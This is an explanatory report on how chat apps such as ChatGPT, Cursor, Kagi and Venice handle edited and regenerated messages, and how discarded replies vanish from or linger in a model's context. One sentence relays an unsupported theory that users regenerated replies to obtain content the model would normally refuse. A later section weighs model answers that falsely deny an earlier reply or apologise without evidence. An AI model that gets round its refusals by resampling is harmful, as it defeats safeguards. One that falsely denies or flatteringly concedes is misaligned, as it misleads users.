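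Overwriting avoids hidden versions. If Gemini removes the old messages from both the thread and the context, the user can read the thread to see which messages the model could have received. The user can then more easily notice that the allergy is missing and needs to be mentioned again.

However, overwriting doesn't change what the user remembers. If they insist that the chatbot recommended lasagne, but the model finds no such advice, nobody can tell from the thread who is right. In Claude, the user could press an arrow to find the recommendation. An accidental edit in Gemini could also overwrite a reply the user wanted to keep, and regenerating might not produce the same one.

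A separate chat preserves the original without hiding it behind a counter, and its title helps the user notice that two plans exist. It suits a large change, such as hiring a caterer instead of cooking. Separate chats for small wording changes quickly fill the sidebar with near-identical conversations, and the user has to remember which one contains the detail they need.

The user can add the extra guests without any of these controls by leaving the first message as it is and writing, "It's now fifty guests, not fifteen." Artificial Ideas recommends this kind of follow-up message in Gemini to keep the original exchange. The follow-up also keeps the allergy in the context in all three products. The model still receives the old quantities, so the user should ask it to recalculate the food and the wine.

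## ChatGPT's disappearing version arrows in 2026

In February 2026, some ChatGPT users lost the version arrows, the usual way to open earlier versions of their messages. The arrows later returned on some accounts and then disappeared again, and by the end of August at least one user had a "version history" instead. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's community forum, where users describe what happened on their accounts and quote replies from support.

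| Date in 2026 | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 February | The arrows disappear on some accounts | User reports |
| Between late February and June | Some users can edit only their latest message | User reports and a secondary site's description of a help page |
| Around May | The arrows have returned for some users and disappeared again | User reports and support replies |
| June | A help page tells users they can edit any message | Official documentation |
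| 20–21 August | The arrows disappear when users reload the page | User reports |
| 31 August at the latest | "Version history" replaces the arrows for at least one user | User report |
| October and November | The help page no longer covers editing | Official documentation |

### The February loss

The main forum thread on the problem, *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, opens with a report from a user who could no longer switch between versions of edited messages in any browser or on any device. Others had also lost the arrows beside regenerated replies. One user in the February thread contacted support on 21 February, about 36 hours after the arrows disappeared, so the problem began on 19 or 20 February.

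Old chats lost their arrows too. A subscriber reports being unable to reach earlier versions in chats "3–5 years old". That must be an exaggeration, because ChatGPT was only a little over three years old.

Whether the arrows disappeared seems to have depended on the account, not the user's computer. Several people with two accounts found the arrows on only one. A user in *Support Can't Restore 1/2 Version Arrows* created a free account in the same browser session and got the arrows back. Someone else suspected that OpenAI had made the arrows a paid feature, but dropped the idea after reading that some subscribers had lost them while some free users still had them.

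By mid-March, the February thread had 83 comments from 45 participants. The problem therefore affected more than a few people, but these counts can't be used to estimate what share of ChatGPT's users had it.

Some of these users had used the arrows to manage the model's context. One asked side questions on separate branches to keep them out of the main conversation, and could no longer reach a reply that had taken ChatGPT 38 minutes to generate. A writer in the February thread regenerated replies, chose one and later told ChatGPT to "go back to option 1 on this message and continue". In a message tree, the model would receive the words "option 1" but not the numbered list of versions that the writer had seen. Without the arrows, the writer also couldn't look up option 1 and paste it in.

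### Old versions in search results and page data

The missing versions still existed. Users who searched their chats found text from old versions in the results, but clicking a result did not open the version it came from.

A user in the February thread found the rest of the text in ChatGPT's page data. When someone opens a chat, OpenAI's server sends the browser data in JSON, a structured text format. The user opened the browser's developer tools, reloaded the chat and selected the network request whose name matched the conversation's ID. According to the user, the response contained every message, including edited versions and other branches, with the links between parent and child messages intact.

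This is one person's account, but it includes ten steps that anyone affected could follow to check it. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation for a tool that converts downloaded ChatGPT conversations, describes the same structure. Each conversation has a collection of linked messages, branches that start where users edited a message, and a "current node" that points to the last message of the active conversation.

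Together, these sources are good evidence that ChatGPT stores conversations as message trees, but they don't show how it assembles prompts. The server sends the browser data for displaying the chat, and separately sends the model text to get a reply. The user inspected only the data sent to the browser. ChatGPT may build the model's context from the active path, but neither source confirms this.

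### The theory of an experiment

Users in the February thread also discussed a flag named "hide_pagination". A flag lets a company turn a feature on or off for selected accounts, and "pagination" here probably means the numbered arrows.

A programming student who had read some of the documentation for Statsig, a service for testing features on groups of users, suggested that OpenAI might be testing a new way to navigate between versions. If so, the flag would hide the old arrows, and a bug would be stopping the replacement from loading. The student called this "massive speculation".

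A forum member in *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?* claims that OpenAI was testing changes to editing and branching on subgroups of users. This fits the differences between accounts and the fact that clearing the browser's cache didn't help. A version history appeared later, which makes it more plausible that a replacement was in development. However, nobody outside OpenAI could see which accounts were in an experiment or whether the arrows were meant to disappear. Another theory, which a user copied from Discord without evidence, is that OpenAI wanted to discourage people from repeatedly regenerating replies to get something the model would normally avoid.

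### What support told users

OpenAI's replies did not settle the matter, partly because they contradicted each other:

| Reply | How it is known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI can see the arrows when it tests the feature | OpenAI's post in the February thread on 20 February |
| The arrows were never an official feature, and old edits will remain inaccessible even if the arrows return | A user's paraphrase |
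| Switching between versions "isn't a currently documented ChatGPT feature" | A user's quotation |
| The missing arrows are "expected behavior at this time" on affected accounts, and support cannot restore them | A user's quotation |
| "Try again" replaces the earlier reply | A user's quotation |
| The available controls depend on the device or browser | Forum posts signed "Mark G." |
| The feature "doesn't seem to be officially released yet" | A later forum post signed "Mark G." |

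The quotations and paraphrases are hard to weigh because users could not always tell whether a person or a chatbot had answered them. Some thought they had been talking to a chatbot, and one warned that OpenAI's AI support "hallucinates constantly". By contrast, when one user corresponded with support by email, support never denied that the feature existed, and it asked for a screen recording and records of the browser's network traffic. In another case, support escalated the problem to specialists on 1 March and again on 10 March.

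OpenAI may well never have documented the arrows, but the claim that it had not released them is much less credible, because ordinary users already had them in 2023. That year, in the thread *ChatGPT's first message Edit button and edited conversation gone (restored Sept 13)*, a subscriber complained that the edit button and arrows had disappeared from existing chats. A user in the February thread recalls a similar fault in 2025 that lasted three to four weeks.

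The posts signed "Mark G." are easier to assess because they appear on the forum under OpenAI's own support presence rather than in a user's retelling. They answer j_dub, who had lost the arrows and believed that editing now overwrote everything (*Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, 2026). Mark G. first replied that the arrows still appeared in desktop and mobile browsers but not in the mobile app. A later reply, on 13 May, said that Chrome still had the arrows, whereas browsers such as Microsoft Edge offered "Branch to a new conversation". A user then reported the same problem in both browsers, attached a screenshot from Chrome, and added that the arrows had disappeared a few months earlier, returned, and disappeared again.

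Mark G.'s first reply relies on "what folks have been seeing", so it may reflect other users' reports rather than knowledge of the design. In *Version switcher arrows missing*, Tommy30 received similar advice after losing a branch that contained a long story. Mark G. suggested opening the chat on a computer. Tommy30 already used both a computer and a phone, and Mark G. then recommended clearing cookies, changing browsers and turning off any VPN.

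The reply about "Try again" also recommends typing "regenerate" as a new message to keep both answers visible. In the medicine example, the model would then receive:

- the question about the two medicines
- the cautious reply, with the warning
- the user's message: "regenerate"

The warning is now in the context, so if the next reply is permissive, the user can ask why the advice changed. But the model writes the new reply after receiving the cautious one, so the new reply is no longer an independent answer and may repeat the warning in different words.

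### Editing only the latest message

While some users waited for the arrows to return, others lost the ability to edit older messages. In the opening post of *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, a user reports that since an update five hours earlier, they could edit only their latest message. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a user had the same restriction and could not regenerate earlier replies either.

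This restriction appears intentional. Someone answered the complaint with a link to the editing section of OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only* describes that page as stating that users can edit only their most recent message and retry only the most recent response. AI Productivity is a secondary source, but its description matches what users reported.

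A user with both problems could neither return to an old branch nor start a new one from an early message. After sending even a stray "hi", they could no longer edit the message before it. They could only copy the conversation into a new chat, and one user who wrote fiction this way ended up with a chat list "filled to the brim with branches".

Two users in the thread say the restriction was for faster loading, but they don't name a source. AI Productivity suggests that the newer models imposed a technical limit. That seems unlikely, because in June 2026 OpenAI told users of the still newer GPT-5.5 that they could edit any of their messages and retry any response. OpenAI had reversed the restriction within about four months, at least in its documentation.

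### August: the arrows disappear after a reload

The next widespread complaints began in August. A user in *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour* had the arrows on 20 August, but they disappeared after a page load. Another user still saw counters such as 6/6 but could not use them to switch versions.

*Urgent regression* (2026), a thread that opened on 21 August, describes the pattern in more detail. When the user edited or regenerated a message, the arrows appeared beside it as usual, but reloading the page could remove them, even from versions created a few minutes earlier. If the user then edited again, the arrows covered only the versions made since the reload. The fault was intermittent. One conversation kept its arrows through several reloads before losing them all.

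In February, some users saw no arrows even after making a new edit. In August, the browser could show versions created while the page was open but often failed to restore them when it fetched the conversation again.

A change to page loading could explain the missing arrows. OpenAI announced in its release notes for 21 August that ChatGPT on the web now loaded long conversations in smaller sections instead of all at once. *Long conversation navigation regressed* (2026) reports that older messages began to load only on scrolling up that same day. If the browser receives only part of a conversation, it may lack the information it needs to show the arrows.

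However, OpenAI's announcement does not mention versions, and the link between the two changes is inferred from their timing. A report in *Urgent regression* is evidence against the link, because the user lost the alternative reply after refreshing a new chat with a single message, and a chat that short would be unlikely to need loading in sections.

Users found ways to bring the arrows back temporarily. One was to generate an image in the chat, find it in their ChatGPT library and select "View Original Chat". Another was to add "?message" to the end of the chat's web address. Other users confirmed these methods worked, which is further evidence that the old versions were still on OpenAI's servers.

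### When the conversation changes by itself

One user in *Urgent regression* lost the arrows and was also "reverted back to a different thread", with no way to leave it. They had been far into an alternative branch the night before. By "thread", the user probably means a branch of the same chat.

Suppose this happened to someone who was writing a sea story with ChatGPT. In this fictional example, the chat contains two versions of the story:

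| Message | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request: write the opening of a sea story | None |
| 2 | The original opening, with a captain named Ines | 1 |
| 3 | The user's request for the next chapter | 2 |
| 4 | The next chapter, in which Ines finds a map | 3 |
| 5 | The regenerated opening, with a captain named Tomas | 1 |
| 6 | The user's request for the next chapter | 5 |
| 7 | The next chapter, in which Tomas loses his ship in a storm | 6 |

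In the evening, the user stops after message 7. The next morning, the page loads messages 1 to 4, without arrows. Without rereading the chat, the user types "Continue after the storm", which the app stores as message 8.

If ChatGPT has changed the active path to match the screen, the model receives:

- messages 1 to 4, the story about Ines
- message 8, the request to continue after the storm

The model can truthfully answer that the story contains no storm. It may also invent one and write a chapter that fits neither version.

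If only the screen has changed, and the server still continues from the previous evening's branch, the model receives:

- message 1, the request for a sea story
- messages 5 to 7, the story about Tomas
- message 8, the request to continue after the storm

The model then continues the story about Tomas while the screen shows one about Ines. In this case, the user's memory matches the context, but the screen shows the wrong version.

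*Urgent regression* doesn't show which of these happened, because the user describes only what appeared on the screen. The user could test this by asking ChatGPT for the captain's name. "Ines" would suggest that the context matched the screen, and "Tomas" that it came from the hidden branch. The user would have to turn off ChatGPT's memory first, since the name could otherwise come from another chat. Even then, the answer would be indirect evidence, and only a record of the text that the server sent to the model could settle the question.

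Despite this gap, the August report is the clearest case of a hidden mismatch in ChatGPT. Users who regenerate a reply or edit a message can remember changing the conversation, but here the active path may have changed while a page was loading. Without the arrows, users also had no sign that another branch existed and no way to return to it.

Another such case may have happened in March, when a user in the February thread wrote that the messages in a chat "randomly went all the way back to the beginning". The only fix this user knew was to find the right branch with the arrows on the web and add a message there. The mobile app would then show that branch normally. Adding a message may have made the branch the current one, but the user doesn't describe what the model received before that.

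In August, another user searched for an old version of a message but couldn't open it. Many hours later, while they were typing in the same chat, the page froze and jumped to that message. The arrows came back until the next reload. If the jump also changed the active branch, a message sent just afterwards would have joined a branch the user had not chosen at that moment.

Some unexpected rewinds are the normal effect of an edit in a message tree. *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt* describes one such case, in which more than 300 later messages disappeared after the user edited an earlier one, although they still turned up in search results. Without working arrows, this looks much like lost data, and a user who had forgotten making the edit could easily believe that the chat had changed by itself.

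### Recovering hidden versions from an export

ChatGPT users disagree about whether exported conversations include hidden versions. In the February thread, a user claims that exports contain only the currently visible reply. The opening post of *Support Can't Restore 1/2 Version Arrows* makes the same claim. In August, a user in *Urgent regression* could not find the hidden branches in the export's HTML file but recovered them all from the JSON file.

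These users may have opened different files from the same download. *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, Portable AI Memory's guide for developers who import chat histories, lists both conversations.json, which holds the entire history with its branching structure, and chat.html, which presents it in readable form. Anyone who opened only the HTML file could reasonably conclude that the hidden versions were missing. A user in *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT* asks OpenAI for an HTML or PDF export with every branch, to replace the "flat file" that hides them.

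The users who reported incomplete exports don't say which file they checked, so this explanation is likely but unproven. OpenAI could also have changed the export between February and August. The JSON file is the best place to look for a lost version.

That file can be difficult to read. The user who recovered the branches uploaded about six conversations to Sol, one of OpenAI's models, and got the text back in two minutes. Another user, in *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, recommends a JSON viewer but warns that a very large export may not display its branches properly. Users could check the original wording themselves by searching for a remembered phrase in an ordinary text editor.

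In the sea story, the user could recover the chapter about the storm this way and paste it back into the chat.

### "Version history" in place of the arrows

*Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT* reports that a feature called version history replaced the arrows "about six days ago". The post dates from 6 September 2026 at the latest, so this user had the new feature by about 31 August. Others had something similar earlier. The "Branch to a new conversation" option was in use by May, and by June *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?* had reported a "see versions" option instead of arrows. OpenAI therefore probably introduced the change to different accounts at different times.

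According to the critic, version history lets users continue from an old version only in a new chat. Temporary chats, which ChatGPT leaves out of the user's chat history by default, have lost the feature altogether, so users who regenerate a reply there can no longer compare the results and continue from the better one.

The critic gives the example of discussing a book with twenty chapters. They would introduce the book and discuss chapter 1, then edit the opening message to start on chapter 2, and so on, creating twenty branches in one chat. In a message tree, the model would receive only the discussion of the current chapter. Under the new design, the user can either keep everything in one chat, where the context grows with each chapter, or split the book across up to twenty chats.

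Separate chats would have helped in the sea story, though, because the user could have opened the one about Tomas from the sidebar.

The critic also acknowledges "the performance benefits of the new feature" and asks OpenAI to let users choose between the two designs. The post contains no measurements, and the benefit may come partly from the change to the way long chats load. OpenAI says that change makes loading faster, but it doesn't mention version history in its release notes.

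By October 2026, OpenAI had also removed the instructions for editing and retrying from the help page that contained them in June, and they were still missing from its site on 21 November. Users may still be able to edit and retry, but the most recent evidence of how ChatGPT handles versions is the forum posts from August and early September. Those posts aren't enough to show whether every account now has version history or whether the arrows have returned.

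## Discarded messages that still reach the model

Some chat apps other than ChatGPT remove old messages from the screen but keep sending them to the model. This leftover text is still in the context although the user thinks it is gone. ChatGPT users who lost their version arrows had the opposite problem, because they could no longer open old messages.

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot to deliver a sofa on 12 May, then remembers a trip and changes the message to 19 May. In this fictional example, the app stores five messages:

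| Message | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's request: deliver the sofa on 12 May | None |
| 2 | The reply: a slot is free on 12 May, from 9 to 11 am | 1 |
| 3 | The edited request: deliver the sofa on 19 May | None |
| 4 | The reply: a slot is free on 19 May, from 2 to 4 pm | 3 |
| 5 | The customer's follow-up: "When do I need to be at home?" | 4 |

The screen shows messages 3, 4 and 5, so the only date on it is 19 May. The model may receive either of two lists, depending on whether the app follows the active path or sends its whole log, the chronological record of every message:

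| List built from the log | List built from the active path |
|---|---|
| Message 1: deliver on 12 May | Not sent |
| Message 2: 12 May, 9 to 11 am | Not sent |
| Message 3: deliver on 19 May | Message 3: deliver on 19 May |
| Message 4: 19 May, 2 to 4 pm | Message 4: 19 May, 2 to 4 pm |
| Message 5: "When do I need to be at home?" | Message 5: "When do I need to be at home?" |

Given the list from the log, the model might tell the customer to be at home on 12 May from 9 to 11 am. Or it might give both dates, because nothing in the list marks message 3 as a replacement for message 1, and the shop could be making two deliveries. Even asking which date was right would puzzle a customer who could see only one.

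Editing the message again could make things worse. Each attempt adds another request to the log, and the old date stays where it was.

### Why an app sends the whole log

tianpan.co's *The Conversation Tree Your Server Stored As A Log* traces the fault to two teams with different designs. The people who build the interface treat the conversation as a tree and display one path through it. The people who build the server add every message, edit and regenerated reply to the end of a log, which is useful for audits and analytics. The error occurs during prompt assembly, when the software copies the log into the model's list in chronological order.

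Keeping the old messages is not the fault. The sofa table contains everything the app needs to build either list.

If nobody edits or regenerates anything, the two lists are identical, so a developer can easily write log-based code without noticing a problem. AI SDK's *Chatbot Message Persistence*, a guide to version 4 of a toolkit for chat apps, includes an example in which the browser sends only the newest message, and the server loads the stored messages and adds the new one at the end. This works as long as messages are only added, but if a developer added an edit button without changing the loading code, both delivery dates would reach the model.

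According to a post on tianpan.co, fluent models make the fault harder to notice. A weaker model would answer contradictory messages with gibberish, and developers would notice in the first week, whereas a strong model writes a sensible answer to the wrong question. This is plausible, but the post names no affected product and contains no measurements, so it explains how the fault arises but not how common it is. The evidence that it happens in real products comes from bug reports and developers' replies to them.

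### Edits that do not take effect

AI Help is an assistant on MDN, a documentation site for web developers. When a user edited their first question, the app also sent the model the original question and its answer, according to fiji-flo (2024) in *fix(ai-help): send correct context when editing question*. In the sofa example, the model would have received messages 1, 2 and 3 when the customer changed the date.

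AI Help already stored its conversations as trees, but the code that followed the tree mistakenly used 0 as a default. In most programming languages, 0 is the position of the first item in a list, so the software probably treated the original question as the parent of the edited one. The project merged the fix on 20 February 2024, six days after fiji-flo proposed it.

Software can also generate the new reply from the wrong point in the history. LangChain's *Branching chat*, a guide for developers of AI agents, describes a conversation as a series of checkpoints, or saved states. When a user edits a message, the software should start from the checkpoint just before that message. In *Edit/Regenerate with useStream adds message at end instead of replacing*, Jourdelune found a case where the software didn't do this. After Jourdelune changed "Hello" to "Modified Hello", the conversation contained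 the original greeting, the reply to it, the edited greeting and a second reply.

Jourdelune found that the software fetched only the ten most recent checkpoints, while the agent created about six per turn. When Jourdelune edited an older message, the software started from the oldest checkpoint it had fetched, which was too late in the conversation. Raising the limit to 100 solved the problem for a while, but even the maximum of 1,000 would cover only about 166 turns. A developer who tested the edit button only on a very short chat could therefore release it without noticing the fault.

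In that case, the old messages also stayed on the screen, so an attentive user could see that the edit had failed, but the sofa customer has no such clue.

A user of the chat assistant from Kagi, a search company, complained that after they edited a message, the model still seemed to have access to its reply to the original. This evidence is weaker because the user judged only from the model's answers. An edited question often resembles the original, so a model could write a similar answer without having received its earlier reply.

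An edit can fail for other reasons too. *UI Bug*, a user's report about Gemini, describes asking for the derivative of 10x² + y² with respect to y, then changing y to x and clicking "Answer Now" while Gemini is still working. The prompt on the screen reverts to the original, and Gemini answers that one, so the user would get 2y instead of 20x. The app appears to have lost the edit, since the screen and the answer both match the old wording.

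### Replaced replies that stay in the context

A discarded reply can affect the regenerated one even if the user has written nothing else. A post in *Kagi assistant sees earlier reply after you edit your message* gives the example of a user who greets the assistant "for the first time" and then regenerates its reply. The app should send only the greeting. According to the post, it also sends the first reply, and the model continues with "hi! we've met before".

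The new reply then continues a conversation that includes the rejected one. Each attempt adds another reply to the list, so the fourth would come after three rejected ones. The 0.42 chance that two yes-or-no replies disagree would no longer hold, because it applies only if the replies are independent.

After the user continues the chat, the context contains the discarded reply, its replacement, and a follow-up that may make sense only after the replacement. tianpan.co suggests that the model often builds on the discarded reply. The user has probably seen that reply, found something wrong with it, and assumes that it no longer counts, so tianpan.co's description of it as one "the user has never seen" can't usually be right.

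In the medicine example, if the app failed to remove the cautious reply that the user replaced, it would send the model both that reply and the permissive one. The context would then match the user's memory, and the model could confirm that it had given a warning, as the user expects.

In *Multiple Regenerations Causing Context Reversion*, Nicole reports a related problem in a role-playing chat on Venice, another AI chat service. Nicole regenerated a reply because it contained logical inconsistencies. Both replies stayed on the screen, and when Nicole wrote the next message, the story continued from the old reply.

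Venice may have sent both replies and the model followed the old one, or it may have sent only the old one. Nicole's impression that the new reply had no effect at all fits the second explanation slightly better. Nicole could check by asking the model about a detail that appeared only in the new reply. If the model answered correctly, the app must have sent that reply too.

Cloudflare found and fixed a fault of this kind in its toolkit that stores messages in a flat table. When a user regenerated a reply, the toolkit should have deleted the old one, but its storage function could only add and update messages, so the old reply stayed in the database and returned the next time the server loaded the chat. Users who reconnected could see duplicate replies, and some requests to Anthropic's models failed because the conversation no longer ended with a user message.

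When a request is rejected, the developer at least learns that something is wrong. In *Message Edit (Time Travel) causes duplicate messages and tool_use validation errors*, ava6969 describes a similar error in another chat interface. Editing a message there left duplicates and could separate the model's request to use a tool from the tool's result, and Anthropic's system rejected the resulting list of messages. Ordinary text, such as the two delivery dates, doesn't trigger this error, so the request goes through.

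Cloudflare's repair deletes stored messages that are missing from the browser's list. This could delete a new reply that the browser hasn't received yet, so the same release limits the deletion to cases where the server already has every message in the browser's list, as happens when a user regenerates a reply.

### Going back while the later turns remain

Some apps let users return to an earlier point and continue from there. In an example from tianpan.co, a user who has reached turn seven goes back to turn two, rewrites turn three and adds four more turns. The active path has seven turns, but a prompt built from the log has twelve, including five from the abandoned attempt.

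The best evidence that discarded messages can still reach the model comes from Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. In *Reverting changes does not reset the context*, a user describes a long, fruitless search for a bug in January 2026. The user went back to the prompt that had started the search, and Cursor restored the files to their earlier state. The agent then began the same search again, although nothing in the conversation before that prompt mentioned it. Cursor's staff confirmed that the context should have been reverted too and called the problem "a design bug in the feature".

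The staff first recommended "Duplicate Chat", which copies a conversation from a chosen message, but withdrew the advice after the user objected that it missed the point. Duplicate Chat turned out to have a similar fault. In February, a user in *"Duplicate chat" is leaking entire conversation* published a simple test:

1. The user tells the agent that they have a task, and the agent asks what it is.
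2. The user asks for the square root of 64, and the agent answers 8.
3. The user duplicates the chat from the agent's first reply, so the copy on the screen contains no calculation.
4. In the copy, the user asks what the task was.

The agent answered that the user had asked for the square root of 64. It could hardly have guessed this, so the test is much stronger evidence than an impression that a model "seems aware" of something. Cursor's staff confirmed that the screen showed the conversation only up to the chosen message, while the model received all of it. They believed a newer version had fixed the problem, but the user got the same result when repeating the test in that version, and the staff passed the problem back to the developers.

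In a third report, *Cursor agent chat history polluted by prior branches* (May 2026), a user resubmitted a prompt after removing a file from it, but the agent still had at least part of the file. A member of Cursor's staff couldn't reproduce the problem. The report may describe the same fault, but an agent in a code editor can often open project files itself, so its access to the file doesn't prove that the old message was in the context.

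In tools that write software, the leftover messages can also contradict the files. Users in *Restore Checkpoint in App Builder* report that after they restored an earlier version of an app in Google's tool, the model behaved as if the later changes still existed. One user restored the same checkpoint repeatedly, hoping for a better result, and took several tries to realise what was happening. If the report is accurate, every attempt that looked like a fresh start still had the previous failures in the model's context.

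Telling the model to ignore old messages leaves them in the context and adds another message about them. In the Google developer forum thread *When reverting to a previous version, clearing the context history*, a user tried this after reverting an app and found that the abandoned instructions still affected the results.

The documentation for OpenCode, a coding agent, describes the behaviour these users expected. When a user undoes part of a session, OpenCode hides the affected messages and restores the files. The user can reverse this until they send a new prompt. OpenCode then removes the hidden messages from the active history.

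Some developers deliberately send the model messages that they hide from the user. An MxChat user, samymsa, noticed that the WordPress chatbot plugin did this when a website's owner had turned off "chat persistence". MxChat's developer confirmed that this was intentional. The model received up to 24 hours of history so that it could follow a visitor from page to page, while the visitor saw an empty chat.

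samymsa objected that visitors would find the chatbot's behaviour inexplicable if it reacted to messages they couldn't see. The developer agreed and released version 3.0.6, which he said would align the screen with the context.

### Following the path back from the latest message

To repair a prompt built from the log, the app can follow the parent pointers back from the latest active message, as in the gardening example:

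```
message = latest message on the active path
list = empty list

while message exists:
    add message to list
    message = parent of message

reverse list
send list to the model
```

For the sofa, this gives messages 3, 4 and 5. The old delivery date stays in the database for the shop's records but doesn't reach the model.

The loop works only if the server can identify the latest active message. In the design that tianpan.co criticises, only the browser works out which messages are on the screen. tianpan.co recommends that the server store a "head", a pointer to the current end of the conversation, and move it when the user goes back. The server also needs to record which version of each edited or regenerated message is active.

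An app can disable editing when the server can't find the right starting point. assistant-ui's *Interrupts and message editing* explains that the toolkit hides its edit and regenerate buttons unless the developer has supplied a way to find the correct checkpoint to resume from. Without one, the browser could shorten the conversation on the screen while the server continued from the full one.

Old conversations need parent pointers before the software can follow them. *Conversation trees*, the change that introduced branching in the open-source app HuggingChat, includes a step to "convert conversations on post", which probably means the app converts an old chat when the user next writes in it. Conversion is simple for a chat without edits, because each message follows the previous one. But if an old log contains both delivery dates and no record that one replaced the other, the software can't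 reliably distinguish an edit from a second request.

Summaries can also keep details from discarded messages. If the shop's app had summarised the chat before the customer changed the date, the summary might still contain "delivery on 12 May" after the original message had left the list. ethanndickson (2026), in *fix*, describes an app that avoids this by cutting the history at the edited message, which also discards any summary made after that point.

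A correct repair has a drawback for users who still remember the old version, because it removes the leftover text from the model's context. If the customer asks, "Which date did I give you first?", the model can't answer from messages 3, 4 and 5, although it could have answered from the log.

### The cost of resending an abandoned exchange

Leftover text costs money even when the model ignores it, because the provider charges for the input to every reply. If an abandoned exchange contains 800 tokens and the app resends it with each of the next 20 turns, the extra input is:

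800 × 20 = 16,000 tokens

At a hypothetical price of $5 per million input tokens, this would cost 8 cents for one customer's abandoned exchange, or $8,000 a month for 100,000 such conversations. Many providers charge less for input that repeats a recent request, so the actual bill could be lower.

The total rises faster if the user keeps revising. If they abandon an 800-token exchange before each of the 20 turns, the app resends the first exchange 20 times, the second 19 times and so on down to once for the last, for a total of 210 copies, or 168,000 tokens. By the final turn, the context contains 16,000 tokens of abandoned text, which takes up space the conversation may need. The first Cursor user had gone back partly because the context was full and the agent's performance had suffered.

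### Saved memories and past chats

The path-following repair applies only to the messages in the conversation. A chatbot with a memory feature may also save facts about the user and add them to later prompts, or retrieve text from past chats. Neither process depends on the parent pointers.

If the shop's chatbot had saved the first delivery date before the customer edited it, the model could receive:

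- a saved memory: the customer's sofa arrives on 12 May
- message 3, the request for 19 May
- message 4, the reply that offers a slot on 19 May
- message 5, "When do I need to be at home?"

The app has followed the active path correctly here, but the old date is in the context anyway.

Saved memories may outlast a branch in ChatGPT. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, a user who lost more than 300 messages after an edit reports that memories about those messages still existed and linked to the same conversation. A fact from the abandoned branch could therefore return in a later reply, though the user doesn't describe this happening. The report is also one person's account rather than OpenAI's description of how memory works.

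It is also unclear whether the software that retrieves past chats for the model includes hidden branches. ChatGPT users could find text from old versions through the search box, which shows its results to the user. If the model's access to past chats relied on the same index, abandoned text could reach the model too, but the users' reports don't establish that this happens.

A program can also shorten the active conversation but keep the original messages where the model can look them up. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a user summarises part of a session, the original messages stay in the session transcript "so Claude can still reference the details". This applies to messages the user has summarised, not to a branch they have abandoned.

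Users can test for these routes with a method like the one in the Duplicate Chat report. They could turn memory off, tell the chatbot an invented delivery password, edit the message to remove it and then ask for the password. If the model gives it, the app has probably sent the old message. If it doesn't, they could repeat the test with memory on and a new password. If the model gives the new password, memory is the more likely route. If it doesn't, memory isn't ruled out, because the feature may not have saved that detail.

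## What a model says when the user quotes a missing reply

When an app leaves a replaced reply out of the context, the user can still quote it. Suppose a user is applying for a travel grant, and the notice says that applications close "at the end of the week of 8 June". In this fictional example, the user pastes the notice into a chat, asks for the deadline and then regenerates the reply:

| Message | Content | Parent |
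|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question: when the application is due, with the text of the notice | None |
| 2 | The original reply: Friday 12 June | 1 |
| 3 | The regenerated reply: Sunday 14 June | 1 |
| 4 | The user's statement: "You told me the deadline was Friday" | 3 |

To get a reply to message 4, the app sends messages 1, 3 and 4. The user's statement is true, because message 2 gave Friday as the deadline. But the only mention of Friday in the model's context is the user's own.

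### Four possible answers

If the model answers "I never said that", it claims more than the context supports. The three messages show only that the one earlier reply among them gives Sunday, but "never" also covers replies that the model didn't receive, including message 2. The answer is therefore consistent with the context but false. It also implies that the user misremembered or invented the quotation.

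A model that replies "You're right, I apologise" accepts the quotation without evidence, since the quoted reply isn't in its context. It might have done the same if the user had read "Friday" on a website instead. The apology is also ambiguous. The user could take it to mean that the deadline is Friday after all, or that Friday was a mistake and Sunday is correct.

*Chatbot apologies* (2025), a paper on how readily chatbots apologise, describes some apologies of this kind as boilerplate that would fit any error. In one of its examples, the chatbot apologises for an error it can't identify and offers to put things right "if you could let me know what the topic was".

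"I don't see that in this conversation" is much closer to what the context supports, and it leaves open whether the user's memory is correct. But the user may reasonably count both versions of the reply as part of "this conversation", since both appeared in the same chat. "I don't see that in the messages I have" is more exact. Even so, someone who read the Friday reply a minute ago may hear it as a polite denial, because it doesn't explain the disagreement.

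The model can add a possible reason: "If you regenerated a reply or edited a message, there may be another version that I can't see." This allows for the possibility that the user read exactly what they quote, and tells them where to look. The model has to say "may" because nothing in the three messages shows that the user regenerated anything. The suggestion is less useful in an app that has deleted the old version or hidden the arrows.

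Whether each answer is correct depends on what happened before message 4:

| Answer | The Friday reply is on another branch | No reply ever gave Friday | The Friday reply is in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I never said that" | False | True | False |
| "You're right, I apologise" | Correct, but without evidence | Wrong | Correct |
| "I don't see that in the messages I have" | True | True | False |
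| The same answer with a possible cause | True | True, though the cause doesn't apply | False |

The model receives the same text whether the reply that gave Friday is on another branch or never existed, so its answer needs to be true in both cases. Only the last two answers meet that requirement.

If the user pastes in the Friday reply from the other branch, the model can compare the reply with the notice but can't confirm having written it.

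The deadline is still unclear, because "the end of the week" in the notice could mean either date. The notice is in the context whichever answer the model gives, so the model can point out the ambiguity and suggest that the user apply by Friday or ask the organisation that awards the grant.

### How models respond to claims they cannot check

A model is in much the same position when a user refers to an earlier chat that it can't access. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports several such cases from real conversations. One user asked, "do you remember our last convo?" The model indicated that it couldn't, and the user moved on to a new task. Another user explained that their laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The model "appeared to play along" and asked whether the user would like to continue.

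In a third conversation, the model asked for more detail without mentioning that it had no record of the earlier problem, and the user supplied the detail. The work got done, but the user could still have believed that the model remembered the rest. The researchers didn't count users who pasted in the relevant parts of the old chat, because those users apparently knew that the model needed the text.

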